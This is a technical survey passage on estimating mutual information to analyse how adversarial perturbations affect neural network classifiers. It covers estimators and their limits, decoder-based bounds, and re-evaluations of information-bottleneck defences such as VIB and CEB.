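Researchers often get a finite number by dividing each unit's range into bins. In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues did this for a small network with tanh units, using 30 bins per unit and 4,096 possible inputs. The binned I(X;T) rose early in training and then fell, which earlier researchers had interpreted as the network compressing its input. When they used ReLU units instead, the binned I(X;T) didn't fall. They attribute the fall in the tanh network to its units drifting towards −1 or 1 during training, which puts many different inputs in the same bin.

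Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the calculation for the tanh network with smaller and smaller bins. The curves converged to the entropy of the inputs, ln 4,096 or about 8.3 nats, so the rise and fall had come from the bins. They conclude that binning measures a geometric property, how tightly a layer clusters its inputs.

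Binning also distorts estimates of label information, although they stay finite because label information can't exceed H(Y). Geiger illustrates this with 512 data points in four equally common classes. If the bins are wider than the gaps between the classes, most points share one bin and the estimated label information is close to zero. If the bins are very narrow, nearly every point has its own bin and the estimate is the full 2 bits. An attack that shrank every value in a layer by the same factor would remove no label information, because the change is one-to-one, but an estimate with fixed bins could fall from 2 bits to zero.

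Goldfeld and colleagues avoid the problem by adding Gaussian noise to every hidden unit, which makes I(X;T) finite. Networks trained on MNIST made about 50 errors without noise and 51 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, but about 2,200 at 0.5. Their estimator for such networks has a guaranteed accuracy, but the guarantee weakens exponentially as the layer gets wider. For one small network, guaranteeing an error of about 0.8 nats would take 4 billion samples, though in practice the estimate stopped changing at 4 million.

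### A data set without repeats

Photographs cause another problem, even without binning. The pictures in a data set are normally all different, and most networks give each one a different representation. Geiger notes that I(T;Y) then equals I(X;Y) at every layer within that data set. This remains true after any attack that keeps the representations distinct, so every such attack appears to have a residual of zero.

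*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that estimating I(X;T) and I(T;Y) to study training is unwarranted in such networks. Geiger, however, considers an estimate of I(T;Y) reasonable if the bins suit the data and the sample is large enough.

The disagreement is partly about which distribution matters. An attack removes label information if pictures of different classes could have produced the same output, but this can't be observed directly in a sample where no output repeats. Any estimate therefore depends on an assumption about pictures outside the sample, usually that similar representations have similar label probabilities. Attacks make this assumption doubtful because they exploit networks whose predictions change sharply between nearly identical inputs.

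### Limits on what a sample can prove

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit that applies to every estimator. Suppose a method takes N samples and gives a lower bound on mutual information that is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. Then, with probability at least 96%, the bound it gives is no more than

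2 ln N + 5 nats

The reason is that rare events can have a large effect on mutual information, which is the KL divergence of the joint distribution P from the distribution Q in which the two variables are independent. If we replace a fraction 1/N of Q with P, the divergence is at most ln N. But N samples from the altered Q have at least a one-in-four chance of including nothing from the replaced part, in which case they can't be distinguished from samples of the original Q. A method that must be right for every distribution has to allow for the possibility that its samples came from the altered Q.

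For 50,000 samples, the limit is 26.6 nats, or about 38 bits. This severely restricts estimates of I(X;T), which may be hundreds of bits or infinite. Certifying even 100 nats would take more than 10²⁰ samples.

But the limit hardly affects label information. With |Y| labels, I(T;Y) can't exceed ln |Y|, which is 2.30 nats for ten labels and 6.91 for a thousand. The theorem applies to samples of 50 or more, and at 50 its limit is already 12.8 nats. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) extends the theorem to other divergences and finds that bounded ones, such as total variation distance, avoid the logarithmic limit. Label information is already bounded, so switching to a bounded divergence would gain little.

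A more serious obstacle is that conditional independence is hard to test. Residual information is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given T, so detecting a loss means rejecting the hypothesis that they are. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no test can do this in general when T is continuous. If a test has a false alarm rate of at most 5% for every distribution with zero residual, its chance of detecting a positive residual is also at most 5%, however large the residual and the sample.

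A continuous T can hold label information in digits too fine for any sample to reveal, so a finite sample can't rule out that the information is still there. The theorem requires T to be continuous, though X and Y may be discrete. If T has only a few values, we can test each value separately. Testing is also possible if we know the distribution of X given T.

The theorem as stated doesn't cover a fully deterministic layer, because X then determines T. It does apply to the parts of the input that such a layer discards. If a layer keeps some continuous coordinates of X and discards others, no assumption-free test can show that the discarded coordinates contained further information about the label.

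### Nearest neighbours

Estimators avoid these limits by making assumptions. Nearest-neighbour methods, such as KSG, infer the probability density around each point from the distance to its closest neighbours. They take little compute and work well when the data has only a few dimensions.

Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, explain why these methods fail for wide layers. If the density has features of size a within a range of size A, the number of samples must be much larger than (A/a)^K, where K is the total number of dimensions. For a layer with 512 values and density features half as wide as the range, that is 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴. They put the practical limit for these methods at around ten dimensions.

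### Estimators that learn a critic

MINE and its relatives train a network, called a critic, to give high scores to true pairs and low scores to mismatched ones. For a critic f, MINE uses the inequality

I(T;Y) ≥ E[f(T,Y)] − ln E[exp f(T,Ỹ)]

where Ỹ is a label drawn without regard to T. A few rare pairs with very high scores can dominate the second average. If the sample misses them, the estimate is too high, so in practice MINE isn't a reliable lower bound. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the proof that a moderate number of samples is enough for MINE.

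When Y is a label, an ordinary classifier does the same job better. Let q(y|t) be the classifier's probability for label y and p(y) the label's frequency, and use ln[q(y|t)/p(y)] as the critic. The first average is then H(Y) minus the classifier's log loss. In the second, averaging q(y|t)/p(y) over random labels gives the sum of the classifier's probabilities, which is 1, so the logarithm is zero and the troublesome term disappears. What remains is

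I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) − log loss

We can turn any other critic into a classifier by making q(y|t) proportional to p(y) exp f(t,y). By Jensen's inequality, the classifier's bound is at least as high as the critic's. MINE is useful when Y has too many values to sum over, such as when Y is another image, but it has no advantage for labels. NWJ, the estimator that gave 1.01 nats in the MNIST experiment, replaces the logarithm with a larger quantity, so its bound is even lower for the same critic.

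InfoNCE, which the MNIST experiment called CPC, trains the critic to pick the true partner from a batch of K candidates. Its estimates vary less than MINE's, but they can't exceed log K. A batch of 128 limits them to 7 bits, which is enough for ten classes but not for a thousand, where the labels can carry 9.97 bits. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) describes a modified version, InfoNCE-anchor, and tests it on Gaussian data, MNIST images and text embeddings with batches of 64, which limit ordinary InfoNCE to 6 bits. The true values ranged from 2 to 10 bits, and InfoNCE-anchor followed them more closely than competing estimators did.

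Classifier-based conditional estimators, such as CCMI, aim at residual information itself. One way to do this is to write

I(X;Y|T′) = I(X,T′;Y) − I(T′;Y)

and train a classifier for each term. The result is a difference between two lower bounds, so it may be too high or too low.

### Diffusion and flow models

Generative estimators learn the distributions themselves. MINDE trains diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, on true pairs and on mismatched pairs. It then adds up the squared differences between the two models' denoising directions at every noise level. This sum approximates the mutual information and has no log K limit.

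*FMMI* (2025) learns a smooth flow that turns one distribution into another. A conditional version maps the distribution of one variable to its distribution given the other, so it doesn't have to model the two jointly. This would suit labels, since each class has its own target distribution. The error depends on how well the flow fits and how smooth the true distributions are. *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (2025) applies a related idea to images and class labels by comparing a model that is given the class with one that isn't.

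A generative model is at a disadvantage on attacked representations because it has to learn everything about T′, including the background and the lighting, to measure a few bits about the label, while a classifier can ignore whatever doesn't help predict it.

### Benchmarks

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared nearest-neighbour, critic and diffusion estimators on data with known mutual information, and found that none was best in every case. Nearest-neighbour methods beat the critics in low dimensions. They were too slow for raw images, but one of them, KSG, did very well on CIFAR-10 images after a trained network had reduced them to a shorter list of features. The critics needed only about 500 samples when the true mutual information was low, and failed when it was high. Diffusion estimators did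 best with high mutual information and many dimensions, but they needed the most data and tended to overestimate when they had too little.

Foresti and colleagues passed simple variables through complicated invertible transformations, which leave mutual information unchanged, and every estimator they tested became much less accurate. An estimator can therefore fail on an adversarially perturbed representation, just as a classifier can, and indicate a loss of information that didn't happen.

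Abdelaleem and colleagues studied how much data the critics need. They generated 500-dimensional variables whose relationship depended on a smaller number of hidden factors, and tested pairs of noisy images that shared only their class. The table gives their results for InfoNCE.

| Data | True value | Number of pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 dimensions, 10 hidden factors | 4 bits | 256 | Close to 4 bits |
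| 500 dimensions, 100 hidden factors | 4 bits | About 100,000 | Only part of the information |
| 500 dimensions, 500 hidden factors | 4 bits | About 100,000 | Far too low |
| Noisy MNIST | 3.32 bits | 16,384 | 3.13 ± 0.12 bits |
| Noisy CIFAR-10, network trained from scratch | At most 3.32 bits | About 100,000 | Still rising |

The number of hidden factors mattered far more than the number of dimensions. With many factors, each one contributes too little for the critic to distinguish it from chance. Residual information in attacked photographs may be hard to estimate for the same reason, if the remaining evidence about the label consists of many faint patterns.

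On CIFAR-10, the estimate settled quickly when Abdelaleem and colleagues used a network already trained on clean images and fitted only a small critic on top. This shortcut is risky for attacked images because the attack may also fool the pretrained network, whose features could then lose label information that the image still contains.

Comparisons between estimates are sometimes more reliable than the estimates themselves. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied perturbations that make training data useless for learning. They reduced each network's features to one dimension at a time and estimated the information shared by clean and perturbed features with four methods: histograms, kernel densities, nearest neighbours and MINE. The methods gave different values but similar trends across perturbations. Such agreement isn't guaranteed, since the estimators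 in the MNIST experiment disagreed about which attack did more harm.

### Fitting a fresh decoder

The simplest and most dependable approach for labels is to measure a decoder's log loss on new data, which is an upper bound on H(Y|T′) for any decoder.

1. Split the original pictures into training, validation and test sets, then run the same attack on all of them. Splitting first prevents two attacked versions of one picture from ending up in different sets.
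2. Train a new decoder to predict the true labels from the attacked representations in the training set. Use the validation set to choose its size and decide when to stop.
3. Measure the average log loss of the fresh decoder and of the frozen one on the attacked test set.

If L_fresh and L_frozen are the two losses, then apart from sampling error

I(X;Y|T′) ≤ H(Y|T′) ≤ L_fresh

misreading by the frozen decoder ≥ L_frozen − L_fresh

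The first line holds without the Markov chain. The actual loss, I(X;Y) − I(T′;Y), also can't exceed H(Y|T′), and this bound doesn't require the Markov chain either. The second line follows because misreading is L_frozen − H(Y|T′).

A hypothetical network has ten equally common classes. After an attack, the frozen decoder's loss is 12 bits and a fresh decoder's is 2.0 bits. Residual information is therefore at most 2.0 bits, and misreading accounts for at least 10 of the 12 bits. At least 1.32 of the label's 3.32 bits are still in the attacked representation.

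The frozen decoder's loss alone proves at least 8.68 bits of misreading, but it doesn't show whether any label information survived. The fresh decoder shows that some did, but it doesn't show that the attack removed any. If someone later trains a better decoder with a loss of 0.5 bits, the bound on residual information falls to 0.5 bits and the minimum misreading rises to 11.5 bits.

McAllester and Stratos point out that their limit doesn't apply to upper bounds of this kind. The sampling error is also easy to control. A single overconfident mistake can have a very large log loss, so we can mix 1% of a uniform guess into the fresh decoder's probabilities. For ten classes, this caps the loss on any picture at 9.97 bits and adds at most 0.015 bits to the average. With 10,000 independent test pictures, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true average loss is at most 0.12 bits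 above the measured one, whatever the distribution.

The method can also be used on larger networks. Kleinman and colleagues trained small decoders on the 512 values in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18, using clean images. Applying the method to an attacked layer also requires running the attack on enough images to train the decoders.

Privacy research shows that a decoder the perturbation was built to defeat can greatly underestimate the label information that remains. *PASS* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) tested six methods that alter motion-sensor data to hide a person's gender. Each method learns its alterations by training against a classifier that tries to infer gender. On a scale that rises with accuracy, these classifiers scored between 0% and 18%, so gender seemed well hidden. New classifiers, trained afterwards on the altered data, scored between 56% and 66%. For a method called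 GAP, the score rose from 0.0% to 64.2%.

The bound applies only to the attack that produced the data. If the attacker adapts to the fresh decoder, the analyst has to generate new data and train again.

### The difference between two bounds

It is tempting to fit another fresh decoder to clean representations and subtract its loss, in order to isolate the rise in H(Y|T′) that the attack caused. But each loss is the best possible loss plus an unknown gap, so the difference is

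L_attacked − L_clean = [H(Y|T′) − H(Y|T)] + [gap_attacked − gap_clean]

Either gap may be the larger, so the difference isn't an upper bound or a lower bound on the true rise.

Suppose the two losses are 2.0 bits on attacked data and 0.5 on clean data, a difference of 1.5. If the clean decoder is perfect but the attacked one is poor, H(Y|T) is 0.5 and H(Y|T′) might be only 0.6, a rise of 0.1 bits. If the attacked decoder is perfect but the clean one is poor, H(Y|T′) is 2.0 and H(Y|T) might be zero, a rise of 2.0 bits. The two losses therefore establish only that the rise is at most 2.0 bits, which follows from the attacked loss alone.

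The same problem affects the conditional estimators that subtract one classifier's result from another's. It also affects DoE, the difference-of-entropies estimator that gave 22.03 nats in the MNIST experiment. McAllester and Stratos, who proposed DoE as a practical way to estimate large values, state that it guarantees neither an upper nor a lower bound.

A lower bound on removal has to come from knowledge of the distribution, as in the exact calculations for small problems.

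### Checking the estimate

A fresh decoder may have a high loss because the attack removed label information, or because the decoder is too weak or has too little training data. Synthetic attacks for which H(Y|X′) is known help distinguish these cases. For example, an attack could replace each picture, with probability one half, with another drawn at random from the whole collection, and keep the original label. If there are ten equally common classes and every picture determines its class, the class shown is the correct label 55% of the time and each other label is correct 5% of the time, so H(Y|X′) is 2.42 bits. If a fresh decoder of the intended design reaches a loss of 2.5 bits on these pictures, it is nearly optimal for this test. If it reaches only 3.0 bits, its loss will probably overestimate H(Y|X′) for real attacks too.

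That test uses undistorted pictures, so it should be paired with a second test that applies an invertible perturbation, for which the correct rise is zero. Adding one fixed pattern to every picture is an easy case. Shuffling the pixels by a fixed rule is much harder, especially for decoders that rely on neighbouring pixels being related. A decoder that passes the test on undistorted pictures but fails the second may miss information that an attack has rearranged.

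The analyst should also train decoders of several sizes and designs, and use the validation set to choose among them. If the loss is still falling at the largest size, the bound is probably loose. The candidates should include the frozen decoder and a predictor that uses only the label frequencies, so that the chosen decoder is unlikely to do worse than either.

Abdelaleem and colleagues apply a similar test to the amount of data by repeating the estimate on smaller and smaller subsets. If the trend is a straight line, they extrapolate it to an unlimited sample. Otherwise, they report a failure. The extrapolated value is a useful estimate of what more data would achieve, but it is not a bound. They also report the value on the training data at the point where the test value peaks, whereas an upper bound on residual information requires the loss on held-out data.

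Finally, the attack should not use the true label, because the fresh decoder could then learn to read a leaked label from the perturbation. The decoder's low loss would still give a valid bound for that attack, but a real attacker who doesn't know the label couldn't produce the same perturbations. Attacking the network's own prediction avoids this, as does choosing a random target in a targeted attack. If the fresh decoder's loss is much lower when the attack uses the true label than when it doesn't, the perturbation is probably leaking the label.

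## Do information measures predict robustness in practice?

Published measurements don't show that networks make fewer errors when they keep more label information under attack, as they would if label information were a good guide to robustness. In one measurement, the network's answers contained complete information about the label even though every answer was wrong. Several others measured something other than label information.

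### Information in a network's answers

Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, measured the mutual information between the true label and the class the network predicted. They attacked a small four-layer network with increasingly large perturbations on 1,000 test images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The label entropy is about 3.2 bits. Because the label and the prediction each have only ten possible values, the mutual information can be estimated by counting how often each pair occurs. With 1,000 images, this estimate would be only about 0.06 bits too high if the two were unrelated.

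On clean images, a network trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) had 90% accuracy and 2.50 bits of information. A network trained without it had 94% and 2.75 bits.

Under random noise, accuracy and information fell to zero together. When an attack pushed every digit towards the next one (0 to 1, 1 to 2, and 9 to 0), information for the network with weight decay fell by about 0.50 bits, then rose to the full 3.2 bits as accuracy went to zero, because the true digit can be worked out if the answer is always the next digit. When the attacker aimed at all nine wrong digits, information fell to zero and then rose to about 0.2 bits, close to the 0.15 bits that come from ruling out one label in ten.

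Galloway and colleagues conclude that once the information is complete, the attack has turned each picture into a genuine member of the target class. That may be true of the largest perturbations, but the curve would look the same if the pictures still plainly showed the original digits and the network consistently misread them. Some of the information also came from the attacker, who used the true label to choose each target, even for digits the network had originally got wrong. As a result, the answers contained 0.7 bits more about the label after the attack than before.

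Measuring the label information in a model's answers can prove that the model misreads attacked pictures, but not that the attack removed information. If the answers contain all 3.2 bits, the attacked pictures must contain them too, so every error is a misreading. But the pictures may still contain the information even if the answers contain none of it.

The paper treats a gradual, shallow fall in information as a sign of robustness, and rates the network with weight decay higher because its information fell by 0.50 bits, compared with 0.75 for the other network. But information fell to about 2.0 bits in both networks, and the fall was smaller with weight decay only because that network started with less information.

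A separate test gave better evidence for weight decay. The researchers started from random noise and altered it until the network classified it as a particular digit with full confidence. The resulting images looked like digits for the network with weight decay but were still mostly noise for the other network.

### Estimates layer by layer

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured information inside the network instead. They trained networks with and without adversarial training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (larger photographs in ten classes). After each pass through the training data, they estimated I(X;T) and I(T;Y) at five layers from 5,000 images, both clean and attacked.

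The estimates for clean and attacked images followed nearly the same course throughout training, although these attacks greatly reduce the accuracy of an ordinary network. The adversarially trained networks are more robust but ended with lower estimates of both quantities, so using these estimates to choose the more robust network would have led to the wrong choice.

The reason is probably the estimators. One used bins, and the other imagines that Gaussian noise of variance σ² is added to the layer. For N images with representations t₁ to t_N, the second gives

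Î(X;T) = −(1/N) Σ_j ln [(1/N) Σ_k exp(−‖t_j − t_k‖² / (2γσ²))]

where γ is 1 for an upper bound and 4 for a lower bound. To estimate I(T;Y), the researchers subtract the average of the same expression within each class. The result is a difference between two bounds, so it isn't a bound itself.

The formula depends only on the distances between representations. Suppose a layer sends every robin picture to one point and every wren picture to another, so its output always identifies the bird. If the points are 3σ apart, the estimate of I(T;Y) with γ = 1 is 0.98 bits. If an attack or a different training method shrinks the distance to σ, the estimate falls to 0.32 bits, even though a decoder can still tell the birds apart every time.

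Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimators describe the geometry of a layer. They also found that the estimates didn't always obey the data-processing inequality, which says that information can't increase from one layer to the next. The study therefore didn't measure how much label information the perturbations removed, or how much remained but was misread by the network.

Its comparisons within one network may be more useful. Cutting images into patches and shuffling them, which destroys shapes, lowered the estimates at the last layer of adversarially trained networks. Increasing the saturation, which mainly destroys texture, had little effect. The researchers conclude that these networks rely on shape and ordinary networks on texture, and suggest that attacks work by adding the texture of another class. The results for ordinary networks were mixed, so the evidence that they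 rely on texture is weaker.

### Perturbed training data

Information measures seem to do better in Zhu and colleagues' study of small perturbations that make training data useless for learning. They compared their estimates of the information shared by clean and perturbed features with the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on each perturbed version of CIFAR-10.

| Training images | Estimated information | Accuracy on clean test images |
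|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.712 | 94.5% |
| Random noise | 0.675 | 94.1% |
| EM (error-minimising) perturbations | 0.640 | 24.2% |
| TUE perturbations | 0.609 | 11.3% |
| AR (autoregressive) perturbations | 0.562 | 17.4% |
| The paper's own method, MI-UE | 0.497 | 10.0% |

Across the paper's ten kinds of perturbation, the rank correlation between information loss and accuracy loss was 0.78. Two of the ten inflate this figure. Random noise isn't meant to prevent learning, and the researchers designed MI-UE to reduce the same information being measured. Without these two, the correlation falls to 0.57, which could easily be chance with only eight kinds of perturbation.

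The study also measured neither removal nor misreading, because the quantity it estimated doesn't involve the label. MI-UE makes the features of images in the same class more alike. If it succeeded completely, all perturbed cats would have one set of features and all perturbed trucks another. Those features would still contain all 3.32 bits about the label, but they would share at most 3.32 bits with the clean features, however detailed those were. The estimate can therefore fall a long way without any loss of label information.

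### A bound for robot control

Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, applies mutual information to vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. Let A* be an expert's action, A the model's action on the clean image and A′ its action on the attacked image. The paper proves that

I(A*;A) + [I(A;A′) − I(A;δ)] ≤ H(A*) + I(X;X′)

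It calls the first term "capability" and the bracketed expression "robustness". The proof uses the fact that I(A*;A) can't exceed H(A*) and, by the data-processing inequality, I(A;A′) can't exceed I(X;X′). Leaving out −I(A;δ) can only make the left side larger.

The proof adds two separate limits but doesn't rule out a model reaching both, so it doesn't establish the trade-off that the paper's title suggests. The paper gives an example where a model does reach both. In that example, the correct action is to copy the input, and the perturbation is independent noise.

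The bound is also very loose for real models. Tai tested OpenVLA-7B, an open robot-control model, on the four task suites of the LIBERO benchmark. Capability and robustness totaled 3.6 to 10.6 nats, while the bound's limit averaged about 2,900 to 6,000 nats, depending on the attack's budget. A version that uses the model's image encoder instead of the raw pixels lowers the limit to between 86 and 142 nats at a budget of 8/255.

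The robustness term could still be useful without the bound, but it didn't track how much damage attacks did. The table gives estimates of the term, in nats, for one of the four suites. The last column is for a version of the model that Tai fine-tuned on attacked images.

| Attack budget | Original model | Adversarially fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 1.26 | 0.20 |
| 4/255 | 1.35 | 0.21 |
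| 8/255 | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| 16/255 | 1.46 | 0.08 |

For the original model, the robustness measure rose slightly as the attack grew stronger. Yet Tai cites an earlier study in which a 16/255 attack reduced the model's success rate on LIBERO from over 95% to under 5%. Fine-tuning on attacked images, which should make a model more robust, lowered the measure by at least 80%.

Poor estimation is part of the problem. For each dimension of the action, the method sorts 200 pairs of actions into a table with 256 cells, so most cells are empty or nearly empty. MINE gave negative values for I(A;A′), but mutual information cannot be negative.

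Even perfect estimates wouldn't solve the problem. I(A;A′) can't exceed the entropy of the model's clean actions, so a model that always makes the same movement scores zero even though no attack can change what it does. Fine-tuning may have lowered the score by making the actions less varied. If an attack reversed every movement, I(A;A′) would be as high as possible, because A′ would still determine A. The measure therefore doesn't show whether an attack removed information or made the model misread it, or whether the resulting change in actions was harmful.

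### Training with an information bottleneck

Information can also be a training goal. Several researchers have hoped that a representation trained with the information bottleneck would also resist attacks.

The variational information bottleneck (VIB), which Alemi and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes this practical for neural networks. The encoder turns an input into the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian distribution, and the network draws T from it at random. Training minimises the average of

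−log q(y|t) + β log [p(t|x)/q(t)]

where q(t) is a fixed Gaussian. The first term is the decoder's log loss, which is at least H(Y|T). The second averages to β times I(X;T) plus a KL divergence that can't be negative, so it is at least βI(X;T). Lowering the sum pushes down an upper bound on H(Y|T) + βI(X;T). The random noise keeps I(X;T) finite.

A drawback of VIB is that it penalises useful information too. With ten equally common classes, a representation that records the class and nothing else has an I(X;T) of 3.32 bits, and VIB penalises all of them. The conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) penalises I(X;T|Y) instead, which leaves out whatever the label already implies. Expanding I(X,Y;T) in both orders, when T depends only on X, gives

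I(X;T|Y) = I(X;T) − I(T;Y)

This is zero for the representation that records only the class. CEB's training loss replaces q(t) with a separate distribution q(t|y) for each class, and replaces β with a weight e^(−ρ), so a lower ρ means more compression. In the usual version, all the Gaussians have variance 1, and the penalty averages to half the squared distance between a picture's mean representation and a learned centre for its class. Training a CEB network therefore amounts to adding noise to the last hidden layer and pulling each picture's representation towards the centre of its class.

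### Promising early results

Fischer compared CEB and VIB on Fashion-MNIST. A standard ℓ2 attack succeeded on 100% of images for an ordinary network, but on only 35.8% for the CEB network with ρ = 0 and for the matching VIB network. On CIFAR-10, a large CEB network reached 97.5% clean accuracy. It was also more robust to gradient attacks than a well-known adversarially trained network at almost every budget, although it was not trained on attacked images.

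In *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, Fischer and Alemi (2020) trained 25 more CEB networks on CIFAR-10 at different levels of compression. Those with ρ below 1 learned nothing. The others had clean accuracies between 93.9% and 95.1%, compared with 87.3% for the adversarially trained network, and many were more accurate than that network even under the ℓ∞ attack used to train it. Networks with more compression were generally more robust.

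Under the ℓ2 attack, the adversarially trained network kept 45.7% accuracy and an ordinary network with no defence kept 66%, which should have caused concern. Fischer and Alemi conclude that adversarial training had failed to generalise to a new kind of attack. Alternatively, the attack may have been failing on the ordinary network, in which case it could have been failing on the CEB networks too.

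### Re-evaluation with stronger attacks

Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) tested that possibility in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*. Alemi, a co-author, had also co-written the original VIB paper and the CEB robustness study.

Most white-box attacks follow the gradient of the loss. If the loss is almost flat around an image, or so jagged that the gradient points in an unhelpful direction, these attacks stall even though a harmful perturbation exists within the budget. This problem, called gradient obfuscation, makes a network look robust to the attacks researchers try first, even though an attacker who searches in another way can still find the perturbation.

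The clearest sign that the fast gradient sign method was missing successful perturbations came from VIB networks trained on MNIST. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square. This removes all the label information, so no classifier can do better than guessing, which gives about 10% accuracy. Yet the VIB networks scored well above 10% under the attack at this budget.

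A 40-step PGD attack with a perturbation budget of 0.2 reduced the VIB networks' accuracy to zero when it was restarted from enough random points. At a budget of 0.1, the VIB networks were less robust to repeated restarts than an ordinary network.

On CIFAR-10, some ordinary, undefended networks scored higher under the usual 20-step PGD attack than an adversarially trained network, which scored 45.8%. Korshunova and colleagues then combined AutoAttack's gradient methods with MultiTargeted, which aims at each wrong class separately, using up to 200 steps and ten restarts. The ordinary networks fell to 0%. The CEB results varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and the best CEB network scored 15.8%. The loss around test images was unusually flat for that network, which explains why simpler attacks had failed.

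Fischer had argued that the CEB network was not obfuscating its gradients, because attacks built on two other networks harmed it even less than direct attacks did. That argument is weak because attacks often transfer poorly between networks, and one of the two other networks was also a CEB network, whose gradients may have been just as misleading.

The best CEB network did better than no defence, but its score of 15.8% is only an upper bound and is far below what adversarial training achieves. The researchers call their results inconclusive on whether bottlenecks help, and they suggest combining bottlenecks with adversarial training.

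Some recent work still uses weak tests. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes LaT-IB, a bottleneck method for training data with wrong labels, and also tests it against attacks. On a version of CIFAR-10 with human labelling errors, LaT-IB kept 69.4% accuracy at a budget of 0.05 and 49.6% at 0.2, compared with 52.3% and 36.6% for VIB. These results use the one-step fast gradient sign method, the same attack that had overestimated VIB's robustness on MNIST. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.2 is more than six times the conventional one, so the true accuracy of both methods is probably much lower.

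### Why compression doesn't select robust features

Bottleneck defences are meant to make a network harder to attack by discarding information it doesn't need, on the theory that attackers exploit this surplus. This fails when the most informative features are also the most fragile.

Korshunova and colleagues show how this happens with a simple problem from earlier work. The label is +1 or −1. One strong feature, also +1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time. The other 100 features are weak, each equal to 0.3 times the label plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. Each weak feature is unreliable alone, but the sign of their average matches the label 99.9% of the time.

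Suppose the representation can keep only one bit. The table compares two choices when the attacker can change every feature by up to 0.6. Information is measured in bits.

| The bit that T keeps | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | I(X;T\|Y) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | 1 | 0.714 | 0.286 | 95% | 95% |
| The sign of the weak features' average | 1 | 0.985 | 0.015 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

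Both choices compress the input equally, but the second keeps more label information and less of everything else. The information bottleneck and CEB both rank it higher at any setting, yet the attack defeats only the second. The attack doesn't remove the label information, since reversing the bit restores 99.9% accuracy.

In the paper's experiment on this problem, a VIB network was more robust than a linear classifier when it averaged its outputs over several random draws of T, but not when it used the mean of T. Since the exact objective favors the fragile bit, the added robustness probably came from the noise or from imperfect training.

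Training may also miss a robust solution that the theory favours. In a second problem, the sign of one widely spread feature determines the label, and the sign of a narrow feature matches the label 90% of the time. The ideal bottleneck needs only the first sign, but the VIB network used both features, so moving the narrow one by 1 caused many errors.

Both I(X;T) and I(X;T|Y) are averages over clean inputs, so two encoders that agree on every clean picture have the same values, even if they treat attacked ones very differently. Korshunova and colleagues make the related point that the training loss doesn't penalise errors on perturbed inputs, so a decision boundary can lie close to a clean picture.

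### Less information in an invertible layer

Adversarial training does penalise those errors, and Terzi and colleagues found that it also lowers the Fisher information that the network's representation and predictions contain about the input. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the Fisher information in the weights fell too as the perturbation budget used in training grew, so the weights could tolerate more noise.

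This seems to contradict another property of adversarially trained networks. If we start from a random image and adjust it until its representation matches that of a photograph, the result looks much like the photograph, even for kinds of images the network never trained on. The representation must have kept almost everything about the input. For an exactly invertible layer, I(X;T) is infinite, so it is unclear what adversarial training has reduced.

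Terzi and his co-authors answer that the Shannon information is still there but the classifier doesn't use most of it. To measure what it does use, they add noise to the network's weights, with more noise in the weights that matter less to the training loss. The "effective information" is the mutual information between the input and the representation that this noisy network computes. It is approximately

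H(X) − E[½ log ((2πe)^k / |F|)]

where F is the Fisher information matrix of the representation about the input and k is its number of dimensions. A smaller F means less effective information.

Dividing a one-dimensional signal by ten shows how both findings can be true. The division is invertible, so it loses no information. But it reduces the Fisher information a hundredfold, and the formula gives a 3.32-bit drop in effective information, because the signal shrinks while the noise stays the same. The lower estimates that Zhang and colleagues found in adversarially trained networks may have a similar cause, since their estimator also compares a layer's spread with a fixed amount of noise.

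Effective information depends on the noise level the analyst chooses. It also concerns the whole input rather than the label, so it measures neither the removal of label information nor its misreading. It does suggest that if an adversarially trained network keeps details its own classifier doesn't use, those details should help with other tasks. To test this, Terzi and his co-authors took two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, one of them adversarially, and retrained only the final linear classifier and the normalisation step before it.

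| New task | Adversarially trained network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 76.9% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 84.7% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.0% | 93.9% |
| Bird species | 35.9% | 53.6% |
| Dog breeds | 66.3% | 88.4% |

The adversarially trained network did better than the ordinary network on tasks unlike ImageNet, such as reading digits, and worse on tasks close to it, such as naming dog breeds. The dog pictures come from ImageNet, so the ordinary network had already learned features suited to them. For the digits, a new linear classifier could use details that the original one had ignored, so those details were inaccessible only to the original classifier.
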